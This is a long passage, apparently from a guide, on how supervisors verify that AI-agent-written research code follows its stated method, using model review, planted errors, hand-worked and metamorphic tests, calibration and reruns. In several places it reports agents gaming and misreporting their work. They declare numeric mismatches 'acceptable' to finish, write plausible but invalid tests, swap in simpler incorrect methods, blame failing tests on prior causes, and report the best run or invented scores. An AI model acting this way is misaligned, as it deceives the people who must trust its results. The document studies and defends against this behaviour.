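The models had the most trouble finding steps that are in the code but not in the paper. Across the real and planted cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 63% of the steps missing from the code but 42% of those missing from the paper. A reader can find missing code by checking for each step the paper describes, but to find undescribed steps they have to judge which of thousands of lines matter.

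Models also find fewer discrepancies when the input is long. GPT-5 found 78% of discrepancies when the relevant code was within the first 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the prompt, and 51% when it came after the first 131,000. A supervisor may therefore get better results by giving a model one claim at a time, with the relevant files, than by giving it the whole project. Most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely too new to be in their training data.

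#### The added sigmoid

An undescribed step can be small. The paper computes σ × f + μ for each signal f, but the code first passes the learned scale σ and shift μ through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. As a result, the scale can only shrink a signal and the shift can only raise it. If f = 2 and the network produces σ = 3 and μ = −1, the paper's formula gives 5. The code changes σ to 0.95 and μ to 0.27, so it gives about 2.17.

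Baumgärtner and Gurevych class this as a paper omission. It could equally count as a difference, because the added function changes what the formula can do. A reader who checks only that the code multiplies by σ and adds μ will mark the claim as matched.

#### Finding an error and confirming it

Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to confirm the 92 cases when given a description of each complaint, but found fewer than half of them without one. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes a similar result from the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who asked several models to check four published theory papers with known errors. ChatGPT Pro sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. This is another reason to ask a model about specific claims, such as whether the code clips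 each patient's gradient before averaging, so that it checks the relevant part of the code.

Most of the discrepancies the models did report were real. For 20 of the papers, the researchers checked 224 reported discrepancies that were not on the original list. They judged 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's to be real, 86% of GPT-5's and 67% of GPT-OSS 20B's. After adding the valid ones and dropping minor mismatches, they had 129 discrepancies in 20 papers, or more than six per paper, compared with 92 in 72 papers on the original list. Users and people reproducing the papers had evidently reported only a small part of the discrepancies.

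The three models' recall against this fuller list was between 41% and 56%. True recall is probably lower, because the list omits anything that all three models and the original reporters missed.

### Reading in both directions

Liu and colleagues thought models missed so much partly because they read in one direction, from the paper to the code. In their system, Dude, one group of agents extracts claims from the paper and looks for each in the code. Another group then lists notable steps in the code and looks for them in the paper.

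A simple version of this found more discrepancies but raised many more false alarms. Agents working from the paper read vague sentences as specific requirements and flagged code that did something else, while those working from the code flagged trivial steps that no paper would mention.

Dude has a remedy for each. An agent on the paper's side compares every objection with the original passage and, if the objection assumes too much, rewrites the claim so that an agent on the code's side can check it again. Two rounds are enough for most claims. A filter also removes steps that have little to do with the paper's contribution. For example, storing numbers at lower precision matters in a paper about saving memory but not in most papers about a new network design.

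The newest published results on SCICOQA's real cases appear to be Liu and colleagues' own, with GPT-5.5. The counts here follow from their percentages:

| Method, with GPT-5.5 | Found, of 92 | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 59 | 64.1% | 4 | 93.7% |
| One agent, told to read in both directions | 59 | 64.1% | 9 | 86.8% |
| Separate agents for each direction, no filter or rechecking | 68 | 73.9% | 18 | 79.1% |
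| Dude | 76 | 82.6% | 3 | 96.2% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Telling one agent to read both ways did not help here, so the benefit seems to depend on making the second reading a separate job. Across four models, Dude's gain over a single agent was largest for steps missing from the paper, at 28.5 percentage points on average. Dude used about a fifth more tokens than a single agent.

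The recall figures may be too high because every system could search the web and could have found the public complaints behind the 92 cases. The comparison between methods is more reliable, and Dude also found more than a single agent on 20 recent conference papers with no existing list of discrepancies. With GPT-5.4, Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, compared with 29 and 3 for the single agent.

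Precision is also more favourable than it may look, because Liu and colleagues excluded valid discrepancies outside the 92 from the calculation.

Dude's remaining errors fit the reading procedure well. One false alarm came from a demonstration notebook that ran a single trial, whereas the paper averaged several. The notebook did not produce the published results, so this was a failure at step 3. One miss involved a sigmoid that restricted a module's outputs to between 0 and 1, apparently the case discussed earlier.

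### Tests in which models find almost everything

Language models did much better in other recent tests. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well they detect errors in papers that estimate the effects of public policies. Their benchmark, CRED, is based on a classification of the errors such papers can contain. The first reasoning models, from early 2025, detected about 30% of the errors. The best models of February 2026 detected five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99%. Over the past year, the lowest price for detecting half the errors fell by a factor of about 90.

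The pattern is similar in medicine. Interia GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports a test of 15 models on three papers about clinical trials, in which researchers had planted errors for a 2008 study of peer review. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, while the 607 human reviewers in the original study found 27%. The human figure probably understates what reviewers can find, because nobody had asked them to list every error and many may have stopped once they had a reason to reject the paper. Anyone who asks a person to check code should therefore ask them to go through the whole list of claims, even after finding a serious mismatch.

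#### Why the results differ

Newer models explain only part of the gap between 47% and 99%. With a single agent, recall on SCICOQA's real cases rose from 41% for GPT-5 to 59% for GPT-5.4 and 64% for GPT-5.5, but the later tests also gave the models search tools and used a different judge. Codex 5.6 Sol and the GPT-6 models are newer still and might do better.

Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than real ones. When the same models did the same task on both kinds in SCICOQA, the eight best found 52.5% of planted cases on average and 39.9% of real ones. CRED's 99% comes from papers with a single error to find, and it would be hard to assemble a set of such papers without planting the errors. Planted errors can still be hard to find, however. For *SciReview*, experts planted plausible conceptual errors and kept those that were difficult for several leading models. GPT-5.4, Gemini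 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely found every error in a text.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, and AI-written papers usually do. They had an AI verifier check 1,000 papers that their own system had generated. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, none was free of errors and 842 had at least one severe error.

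The tasks also differ. CRED covers the kinds of error in its own classification, which suits studies of policy. In SCICOQA, models had to search a whole code project for any departure from a particular method, such as one extra function in one layer. This task is closer to what the hospital's supervisor needs. But people wrote nearly all of SCICOQA's code, and agent-written code may be harder to review. OpenAI found that its automated reviewer's performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code when reasoning time was reduced.

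Finally, recall means little without precision, because a reviewer that flags every line will catch every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, so they report no precision figure to go with the 99% recall of Codex 5.6 Sol. They also found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding when a person should check the result. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 real errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its reports were correct.

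### Estimating how many divergences are left

None of these figures gives the recall of a particular reviewer on a particular project. A supervisor can estimate it by having two reviewers read the same code separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 8 divergences, reviewer B finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. B found 4 of A's 8, which suggests that B finds about half of what is there. If B's 6 are half of the total, the total is 12:

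8 × 6 / 4 = 12

Together the reviewers have found 8 + 6 − 4 = 10, so about 2 are left. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

The supervisor has to remove false alarms first. If two of the items that only A reported turn out to be wrong, the estimate becomes 6 × 6 / 4 = 9, with one left to find. Small numbers also make the estimate rough. With the original counts but 3 findings in common instead of 4, the estimated total would be 16, with 5 left to find. With 5 in common, it would be 9.6, with fewer than one left.

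The formula assumes that the reviewers' chances of finding each divergence are independent. Suppose the code has 20 divergences, but 8 are too subtle for either reviewer to notice. The reviewers could still find 8 and 6 with 4 in common, and the formula would still give 12. Shared blind spots make the overlap larger than it would be if the reviewers were independent, so the estimate is too low. Two runs of the same model are therefore a poor choice of reviewers. Different models can find many divergences that the others miss. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the extra discrepancies in 20 papers, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported 34 of GPT-OSS 20B's 69 valid findings.

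The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on the data loading and B on the training loop, they will have few findings in common even if each is thorough, so both reviewers should cover the whole contract and all the code.

#### Planting known errors

The other approach is to plant divergences in a copy of the code and count how many a reviewer finds. Suppose the reviewer finds 7 of 10 planted divergences and also reports 14 real ones. If the reviewer found the same 70% of the real divergences, the code has 14 / 0.7 = 20 of them, and the reviewer missed 6.

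But real divergences may be harder to find than planted ones. GPT-5 found 70% of SCICOQA's planted cases but only 41% of the real ones. A reviewer with the same gap would have missed about 20 real divergences, not 6. Ten planted errors are also too few to estimate recall precisely, since finding 7 of 10 is compatible with a true recall from about 35% to 93%.

Someone other than the reviewer should write the errors that the supervisor plants, since GPT-5 did unusually well on SCICOQA's planted cases, which it had written itself. Each error should leave the program running but change what the experiment tests. In the hospital's code, for example, the supervisor could clip each layer separately, reuse the same noise at every step, or leave out patients with missing measurements. Leaving out patients isn't in the contract, so that error tests the reading from code to contract.

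Tests that plant errors in papers can serve as a model for this. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a test from 713 planted errors, each designed to undermine one of a paper's key claims. A reviewer's report also needs strict scoring. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment with 36 planted errors in which a finding counted only if the participant identified the specific claim that had changed. By that standard, "the clipping may need review" would not count as finding the swapped order.

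The reviewer shouldn't know how many errors to expect, and the altered copy should stay separate from the code that produces the results. If the reviewer misses the planted clipping swap, reading alone isn't enough to verify line 3 of the contract, and the supervisor has to check it by running the code.

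## Testing the code where the right answer is known

A reviewer may miss the swapped clipping when reading the code, but running it on three made-up patients exposes the error. A dynamic check runs the code and examines what it does. The most familiar kind is a software test, which gives a program an input and compares the output with the right answer. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that identifies leap years. For 1900, the correct output is no, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

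Research code rarely comes with answers like this. The hospital trains its model because nobody knows in advance what the trained model will look like, so there is nothing to compare the result with. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable" in 1982. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. A crash is a weak oracle, since it shows that something is wrong even when nobody knows the right output.

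Barr and colleagues also describe partial oracles, which can be used to check the output for only some inputs. These are often enough. Anyone with the contract can work out what a single training step should do with data from three patients, even though nobody can say in advance how accurate the hospital's model should be after 4,000 steps.

### Small cases worked by hand

The three gradients 10, 0.5 and −0.5 make a good first test. With a clipping threshold of 1 and the noise switched off, the method gives 0.33 and the swapped code gives 1.

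The test has to call the function that the training run uses. The hospital's program contains a correct `clip_each` that nothing calls, so a test of that function alone would pass. Testing a whole training step is safer. The test can use a model with one parameter and a loss equal to the parameter times the patient's value, so that each patient's gradient is that patient's value. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, the parameter should move by 0.33.

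A hand-worked case is useful only if the likely mistakes give a different answer. It reveals the swap only if at least one gradient exceeds the threshold. To find code that clips each layer separately, the supervisor needs a model with at least two layers. Suppose the threshold is 1 and one patient's gradient has length 1 in each of two layers, so its total length is 1.41. The method scales both parts down to 0.71, while layer-by-layer clipping leaves them at 1. Test data for an eligibility rule should include somebody exactly on the boundary, which would have exposed the strict inequality in the retina study.

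A test can also miss errors if its tolerance is too loose. One that accepts any answer within 1 of the right one would pass both 0.33 and 1. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined how agents checked their own programs for finite element analysis, which calculates stresses in a structure by dividing it into small pieces. Among finished programs that failed the benchmark, it found 11 cases (4.4%) in which the agent's tests were too permissive to detect meaningful numerical errors. Other agents had left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs.

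Tests on small cases provide little evidence of how code will handle real data, which may contain missing values, duplicates and odd formats. An agent may also fit its program to the small case. When an agent tried to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes, its early proposals included setting fixed sizes for internal data structures to suit the small development dataset.

### Comparison with a trusted program

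The hifiasm project is one of eight that Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report that OpenAI published in July 2026. In each, scientists used coding agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite research software, mostly for genetics. They wrote the accounts of their own projects afterwards, and the report's coordinators did not reproduce every result. The projects were not a random sample and had no comparison group, and OpenAI sells one of the agents involved. The report therefore can't show how often agents make mistakes, but it describes in unusual detail how people found particular ones.

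Several of the projects had an existing program to compare the new code with. Comparing the two is the most direct way to deal with the oracle problem, because the old program gives an answer for any input.

#### The last ten per cent of a genome aligner

STAR is a widely used program that matches short pieces of sequenced RNA, called reads, to their positions in a genome. It has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and active development appears to have stopped. A group of scientists had Claude Code rewrite it in Rust. They gave both programs the same 10,000 yeast reads and compared five items of output, including each read's position. The two programs agreed on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired ones. These figures exclude ties, where STAR chooses at random between equally good positions.

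Getting from about 90% to that level was the hard part. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing any one of them lowered the overall agreement, and the agent then undid the fix. This can happen with only two bugs. If one shifts a position by +1 and the other by −1, the output is right, and fixing either one alone makes it wrong.

The scientists solved the problem by letting the agent add debugging output to both programs. The agent could then follow a single read through each program and find the first step where the two differed. The scientists also let the agreement between the programs fall for a while as the agent fixed the bugs one at a time. One recurring mistake was `>=` where STAR has `>`, which often made no difference to the output.

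The comparison that gave 99.8% covered only the items the scientists had chosen. When they ran the new aligner inside a complete analysis pipeline, they found that a quality score was too high by 33, which doubled the reported average, and that missing fields degraded later estimates of gene activity. A percentage also does not show where the errors are. Twenty wrong reads in 10,000 may be harmless if scattered across the genome, but they could change a conclusion if they all come from one gene.

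#### A correlation of 0.991

In another project, agents rewrote HART, a statistical method that uses decision trees to estimate how people's preferences depend on their characteristics. On data from 946 bank customers, the first rewrite's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original program's. Yet 11 of the 14 coefficients failed the project's test for averages, which allowed a gap of at most 0.25 standard deviations from the original. One coefficient was off by 1.20.

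Both results can be true because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If the original program gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the rewrite gives 3, 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1 although every number is wrong.

The cause was a real divergence from the method. To avoid overfitting, HART pulls its estimated effects towards zero by an amount that adapts to the scale of each coefficient. The agents had replaced this rule with one fixed constant for all 14, which could not have been right for every coefficient. The figure of 11 is approximate, since changing only the random seed changed it. The scientists later restored the adaptive rule, but their account doesn't give a new count of failing coefficients.

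#### Choosing the standard in advance

The supervisor should list the quantities to compare and set a tolerance for each before seeing the results. Philip Ewels, who led a rewrite of 15 quality-control tools, found that the agent nearly always noticed small numerical differences from the originals but would declare them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" to finish the task.

How closely the new code's output should match the old code's depends on the project. One agent sped up a program that simulates DNA reads, and the faster version's output had to match the original's byte for byte. The team that moved MHCflurry, an immunology model, to a new software library allowed tiny numerical differences across 315 test cases. They also loaded the old model's trained weights into the new code. If they had retrained the model instead, they could not have told a coding error from ordinary variation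 between training runs.

A new method has no trusted program to compare against, but at certain settings it often becomes an old method. If the hospital sets the clipping threshold extremely high and the noise to zero, its private training should match ordinary training exactly. Comparing the two would reveal a wrong learning rate or a missing layer, but not the swapped clipping, because neither version clips anything at that threshold.

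### Recovering a known answer from simulated data

When there is no program to compare with, a researcher can generate data for which the answer is known. Suppose the code estimates how much a drug lowers blood pressure. The researcher generates 1,000 imaginary patients, half of whom take the drug, and makes the drug lower their pressure by exactly 5 units. Patients' blood pressure also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 10 units. The code should return an estimate near 5.

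A single run usually gives an estimate between 3.8 and 6.2, so it can reveal a reversed sign but not a small bias. If the researcher generates 100 such datasets, the average estimate should fall between about 4.9 and 5.1. An average of 4.6 would point to an error, though 4.6 is within the normal range for a single run.

The hospital can test its noise in a similar way. If every patient's gradient is zero, only the noise moves the model. The contract specifies σ = 1.2, C = 1 and a batch of 250, so each parameter should move by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.2 × 1 / 250 = 0.0048. Over 10,000 steps, the measured value should be within about 1.4% of that. If the supervisor runs this test with the settings recorded for the real run, it also exposes the wrong threshold of 10, because that makes the noise ten times larger. However, the swapped code passes with the right settings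 because its noise matches the contract.

Simulated data can test only what the researcher put into them. In the retina study, the agent included the number of injections, against the plan's instructions. Simulated patients would reveal that mistake only if injections affected their outcomes.

Geneticists sometimes test a detection program by inserting mutations at chosen places in real DNA reads and checking whether the program finds them. The reads keep the noise and quirks of a real sequencing machine, but the editing can leave traces of its own. In a test described by Li and colleagues, BamSurgeon, the standard tool for inserting mutations, left a recognisable pattern in nearly every read it edited, so a program could respond to the pattern instead of the mutation.

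### Simulation-based calibration

Some statistical programs return a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for what is believed about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. It combines the prior with the data to produce an updated distribution, the posterior. For complicated models, a program called a sampler draws random values from the posterior. The average of these values can be right even when their spread is wrong.

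Simulation-based calibration tests the whole distribution:

1. Draw a "true" value from the prior.
2. Simulate data using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the data and collect its draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the true value. This is its rank.
5. Repeat the process hundreds of times and plot the ranks.

If the sampler is correct, the true value behaves like one more draw from the posterior, so every rank is equally likely. With nine draws, the true value has a 10% chance of landing in each of the ten positions. A plot of the ranks that slopes to one side means the sampler's draws are systematically too high or too low. A plot with peaks at both ends usually means the draws cover too narrow a range.

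This test found a bug that comparing averages had missed. Before the HART rewrite, agents had rewritten bayesm, a package of Bayesian models used in marketing, and then added a new kind of sampler. The new sampler's averages agreed with the old one's, but the ranks for one parameter, which describes how preferences vary between people, were tilted. The agents had made an error in how the sampler constructs its path through the possible values. After the correction, the ranks were consistent with a flat plot in checks with 500 to 1,000 simulated datasets per model.

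The same project shows that the choice of test problem can hide a bug. The new sampler uses the variance of each parameter to take larger steps for parameters that vary more widely. The agents' code returned one divided by the variance instead. In the first models tested, all the parameters varied by about the same amount, so the error was about the same for each and an automatic adjustment of the step size cancelled it out. The bug became obvious only in a model where one parameter varied about nine times as widely as the others, because the sampler barely moved that parameter.

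Calibration can also miss errors. A sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior will pass, because the true value also came from the prior. Researchers should therefore also check that the estimates move towards the true value as the amount of data grows. The ranks will also look fine if the simulation and the sampler contain the same wrong formula. The test takes a lot of computation, since it requires hundreds of complete analyses.

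### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks how the output changes when the tester changes the input in a known way, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output for any input. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes this as turning relations among several runs into test oracles.

The hospital's privacy guarantee provides such a relation. After clipping, each patient contributes a value between −C and C. Replacing one patient with another can therefore change the sum by at most 2C, and the average of n patients by at most 2C/n. With C = 1 and three patients, the average can change by at most 0.67.

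Now replace the patient whose gradient is 10 with one whose gradient is −10. The correct code goes from 0.33 to −0.33, a change of 0.67, which is exactly at the limit. The swapped code goes from 1 to −1, a change of 2, so it fails. As a program, the test is short:

```python
def test_one_patient_limit():
    before = one_step([10, 0.5, -0.5], C=1, sigma=0)
    after = one_step([-10, 0.5, -0.5], C=1, sigma=0)
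    assert abs(after - before) <= 2 * 1 / 3 + 1e-6
```

`one_step` runs the hospital's own training step on the one-parameter model and returns the signed change in the parameter. Setting `sigma` to zero switches off the noise, which would otherwise make the output differ between the two runs. The tolerance of `1e-6` prevents rounding errors from making correct code fail the test.

Other relations also hold for the method, but most of them can't detect this mistake:

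| Change to the input | What the method requires | Correct code | Swapped code | Finds the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 10 with −10 | A change of at most 0.67 | 0.33 to −0.33 | 1 to −1 | Yes |
| Replace 0.8 with −0.8 | A change of at most 0.67 | 0.27 to −0.27 | 0.27 to −0.27 | No |
| List the patients in reverse order | No change | 0.33 both times | 1 both times | No |
| Enter every patient twice | No change | 0.33 both times | 1 both times | No |

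(The second row starts from gradients of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.5, and the others from 10, 0.5 and −0.5.)

An agent asked for metamorphic tests could easily write the last two, which are true and simple, and report that the code passed. The useful relation comes from what the clipping is meant to do.

The limit is also only an upper bound, so a program that always returns zero would pass, as would one that clips at 0.5 instead of 1. The hand-worked case catches both errors, so the supervisor should use both tests.

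### Switching a component off

To check whether a component of a program does anything, the supervisor can switch it off and run the program again with the same random seed. If the new results are identical to the original ones to the last digit, the component had no effect. This test would have exposed the Lossfunk loss that could not train its model.

A version of this helped with the genome aligner, STAR. Some sections of STAR's code apply only to long reads, and the agent kept basing decisions on them although the project used short reads. Once the agent was editing STAR itself, its changes to those sections had no effect on the output, so it had to look elsewhere.

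Switching off a component can leave the result unchanged even when the code is correct. Clipping, for example, has no effect if all the gradients are small. A component can also change the result and still be wrong. In the swapped code, removing the clipping changes the step from 1 to 3.33, but the clipping there doesn't do what the method requires.

If a component draws from a shared random number generator, switching the component off changes the numbers drawn afterwards, and later results may differ for that reason alone. Giving each component its own generator avoids this.

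### Shuffled labels and a handful of examples

Two quick tests suit programs that train a model to predict labels, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

In the first test, the researcher assigns the labels to the scans at random and trains the model as usual. The scans no longer predict the labels, so the model should do no better than chance on the test set. With two equally common labels and 1,000 test scans, its accuracy should be between about 47% and 53%. A much higher accuracy means that information about the test labels is reaching the model.

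Which leaks the test can find depends on how the labels are shuffled. Suppose a task has two possible answers and 57% of the test examples also appear in the training set, the same overlap as in the AI Scientist's workshop paper. If copies of an example share one random label, a model that memorises the training set scores about 79% (57% plus half of the other 43%), and the leak is obvious. If every copy gets its own random label, memorising doesn't help, so the score stays near 50% and the test misses the leak. The test also misses a leak through a column recorded before the shuffle, such as a treatment that doctors give only after diagnosing a tumour, because shuffling breaks the link between that column and the labels.

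The other test checks that the model can learn at all. The researcher trains it on only a few examples, perhaps eight, until it reproduces their labels. Most neural networks can easily memorise eight examples, so a failure suggests that the loss, the gradients or the updates are broken. The researcher should compare the predictions with the labels in the original file. At Lossfunk, the agent's code passed zeros to the model in place of real rewards. A model can learn to predict those zeros, so it could pass the test if its predictions were compared only with the values the code supplied.

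Correct code may fail this test if the method deliberately limits memorising, as private training does by adding noise. Many wrong programs pass it. The swapped clipping doesn't stop the model from learning, so neither of these quick tests would find it.

### When the test is wrong

A test can fail even when the code is correct. HelixForge, another of the eight projects, is a program for planting mutations in DNA reads. One of its checks looked at whether reads from the two strands of the DNA appeared in reasonable proportions, which is called strand balance. The check examined only a sample of the reads, and it reported an imbalance that its sampling method had created. The agents changed the program to fix the imbalance, although the program was fine.

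If the scientists had accepted the agents' change, they would have introduced an error into working code because of a faulty check. It therefore makes sense to run a failing test on something that should pass, such as the original reads or the output of a trusted tool, before editing the program. If that fails too, the test is probably wrong.

### Who should write the tests

James Ferguson, a scientist who used Claude Code to write svb, a library for compressing data from DNA sequencers, found that the agent repeatedly tried to replace the specified method with a simpler, incorrect one. It also wrote tests that looked plausible and passed but were not valid. Ferguson caught the substitutions by reading the code at every iteration. To check the finished library, he had svb decode data encoded by an established library, and had that library decode data encoded by svb. If svb had only decoded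 its own output, matching mistakes in its encoder and decoder could have cancelled out.

One problem is that a model writing tests often takes its expected answers from the code it is testing. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured this with 318 faulty pieces of real Java software, each with a corrected version. They asked 11 language models from 2025 to write tests and ran every test on both versions.

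| What the model saw | Tests that accept the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

A test accepts the bug if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one. Models that saw faulty code wrote more tests that accepted the bug than tests that exposed it. Adding a description hardly helped while the code was visible, but removing the code did. The models had written these descriptions from the faulty code, so some descriptions probably repeated the bug. A supervisor with a contract written before the code is in a better position, because the contract can't have copied the bug from the code.

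More than nine in ten of the tests written from faulty code did not distinguish between the two versions. The number of passing tests is therefore weak evidence of whether the code is correct.

More recent evidence from general software supports the same conclusion. *FeatureArc*, an October 2026 benchmark whose agents include Claude Opus 5.5, has agents add features to a program in stages. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, its work passed the benchmark's hidden tests only 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before.

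Models can write good tests when they have the right information. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by a model detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs, compared with 17.2% for existing tests written by people. But the model was given information relevant to each bug, while the human tests were general. The result shows that a model can turn a known concern into a working test, which is useful to a supervisor who knows which errors to look for.

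The source of the expected answer therefore matters more than who writes the test. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to to defend a test's result. If one could point only to the code itself, the test can detect later changes but not existing bugs. For research code, the expected answers should come from the method description or from something outside the project, such as a trusted program, a published value or a hand calculation.

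The supervisor can give the contract, the function names and the inputs each function takes to a separate agent that can't see the code. For each test it writes, this agent states which line of the contract the test checks and shows how it worked out the expected answer. The supervisor checks the arithmetic. The coding agent may run the tests but not edit them. Separating the agents doesn't guarantee independence, since both may misread the same line in the same way.

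*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study based on data from 2025, anticipates that scientists may move from designing their own checks to judging checks that agents design. It argues that this judgment will still depend on how well scientists understand their data and what results to expect. For example, to recognize that a test with small gradients is worthless, the hospital's supervisor has to know why the method clips each patient's gradient separately.

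### Checking that the tests can fail

Barnes points out that passing tests don't prove that incorrect code would fail them. Mutation testing checks this by breaking the code on purpose, for instance by changing a `<` to a `>`, and seeing whether at least one test fails. Barnes considers it especially important when one agent writes both the code and the tests. Software packages can make the changes automatically, and an agent can suggest where to make them. Each change needs its own copy of the code, because several changes in the same copy can interfere with one another.

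Random changes to symbols are a start, but a supervisor learns more from the mistakes that would change what the experiment tests. For the hospital's code, the results would be:

| Error planted in correct code | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| Average the gradients before clipping | The hand-worked case with 10, 0.5 and −0.5; replacing 10 with −10 |
| Clip each layer separately | The hand-worked case with two layers |
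| Divide the noise by the batch size twice | The noise test with zero gradients |
| Reuse the same noise at every step | The noise test, if it measures variation from step to step |
| Leave out patients with missing measurements | None of them |

The last row shows a gap in the tests, which all start from gradients or made-up patients and never run the code that loads the real records. The supervisor can test that code by giving it a file of ten patients, two with a missing measurement, and checking that all ten reach the training step.

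## Running the experiment again and writing the code twice

Even if every test passes, the supervisor doesn't know whether this code produced the numbers in the report, or whether other code for the same method would produce them too. In a rerun, someone executes the same code with the same data and settings to check whether it produces the reported numbers. In a reimplementation, someone who hasn't seen that code writes a new program from the method description and compares the two programs' results.

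Suppose the hospital's agent reports that its private model identifies high-risk patients with 84% accuracy. If the agent invented that figure, a rerun will probably give a different one. But if the code averages the gradients before clipping them, every rerun will give about 84%. A second program might clip the gradients before averaging them and so reveal the mistake.

| Fault | Rerun of the same code | Reimplementation |
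|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the number | Finds it | Usually finds it |
| The agent reported the best of ten runs | Finds it if the gain exceeds normal variation | The same |
| The result depends on an unrecorded setting | Often finds it | Often finds it |
| The code averages before clipping | Misses it | Finds it, unless the second program has the same fault |
| The contract contains the wrong formula | Misses it | Misses it |

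### Why reported numbers fail to come back

*ScientistOne*, a paper from Google researchers, traces 22 failed score checks to their causes. In 13 cases, the paper and the code measured the same thing but the values differed by more than the audit allowed. Nine of these gaps were below 5%, small enough to come from the choice of random seed. But in all nine the paper reported the better score, and chance alone would favour the paper only about half the time. An agent that runs its program several times and reports the best score would produce this pattern.

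Another four cases came from AI Scientist-v2, where the model that wrote the paper had access to scores from every stage of the project. One paper reported a score of 25.39, which came from a different version of the program, while the submitted code scored 22.79. In the other five failures, two papers had no usable score, two reported a different measure from the one the scoring script calculated, and one program could not finish within the audit's limits.

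A rerun can also reveal that a result depends on the computer's settings. One AI Scientist-v2 program tuned itself only when a particular environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program) was absent. It scored 26.26 during the agent's search and 22.34 in the audit, where the variable was present and the program skipped the tuning. The variable seems to belong to scoring code that the researchers added, so this failure may not be the agent's fault. Even so, a supervisor needs the exact launch command and environment of the original run.

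### Deciding whether two numbers agree

Most machine learning experiments can't be expected to give exactly the same result when rerun. Different seeds give different results, and even with the same seed, a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits. The supervisor should therefore decide how large a difference to accept before seeing the new result.

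The *ScientistOne* audit ran each scoring script five times and accepted a paper's score if its relative distance from the average was at most

max(1%, 3σ / |mean|)

where σ is the standard deviation of the repeated scores. For illustration, take a mean of 4,310 and a σ of 40. The tolerance is 3 × 40 / 4,310 = 2.8%, so any reported score from 4,190 to 4,430 passes. If σ were only 5, the formula would give 0.35%. The 1% minimum would then apply, and the range would be 4,267 to 4,353.

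This rule is a reasonable default, but it has weaknesses. Five runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. The rule also allows large differences when a program's results vary widely. With a σ of 400, the tolerance is 28%, so a paper could report 5,400 and pass. The rule suits a paper that reports a single run, but an average over many runs varies less and needs a narrower tolerance.

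A rerun can also reproduce a paper's number within tolerance without supporting its conclusion. Suppose the paper reports 4,310 for the new method and 4,250 for its rival, and the rerun of the new method gives 4,210. That is within 2.8% of the reported figure, but the new method now scores below its rival. The supervisor should rerun both methods and set a separate tolerance for the difference between them.

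The choice of tolerance is of limited importance, because agreement between results is weak evidence that the code follows the described method. AutoResearchClaw's paper described STAR, a scheduling system that its code lacked, yet its results missed the tolerance only narrowly. A slightly looser rule would have passed the paper.

### ReAgent: 96 projects, read and rerun

*Beyond the Text* measures how often this happens. Its researchers built ReAgent, an auditing system that compares a project's code with the claims in its report and then runs the experiments. They tested it on the public output of AutoSOTA, a research agent that looks for improvements to leading AI models. AutoSOTA's developers had released 188 repositories (project folders with code and results), and the researchers kept 96 of them. The other 92 could not be properly checked, because 79 lacked a dataset or trained weights,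 10 lacked code and 3 lacked a report.

To establish the right answers, three Claude models searched the repositories for problems, and three of the researchers checked everything they found. The researchers also looked again at repositories where the models had found nothing. In 28 of the 96 repositories, the report and the code were inconsistent. The most common problems were an implementation that differed substantially from the description (10 cases) and leakage of test data or labels (7). The seven main categories contain only 27 problems, so at least one of the 28 repositories must be on the list for something lesser, such as a missing dependency or an exposed password, and may not have a divergence.

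The reported numbers came back in 33 repositories, and 8 of those 33 did not implement what they claimed:

| | Code consistent with report | Code inconsistent with report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers came back | 25 | 8 | 33 |
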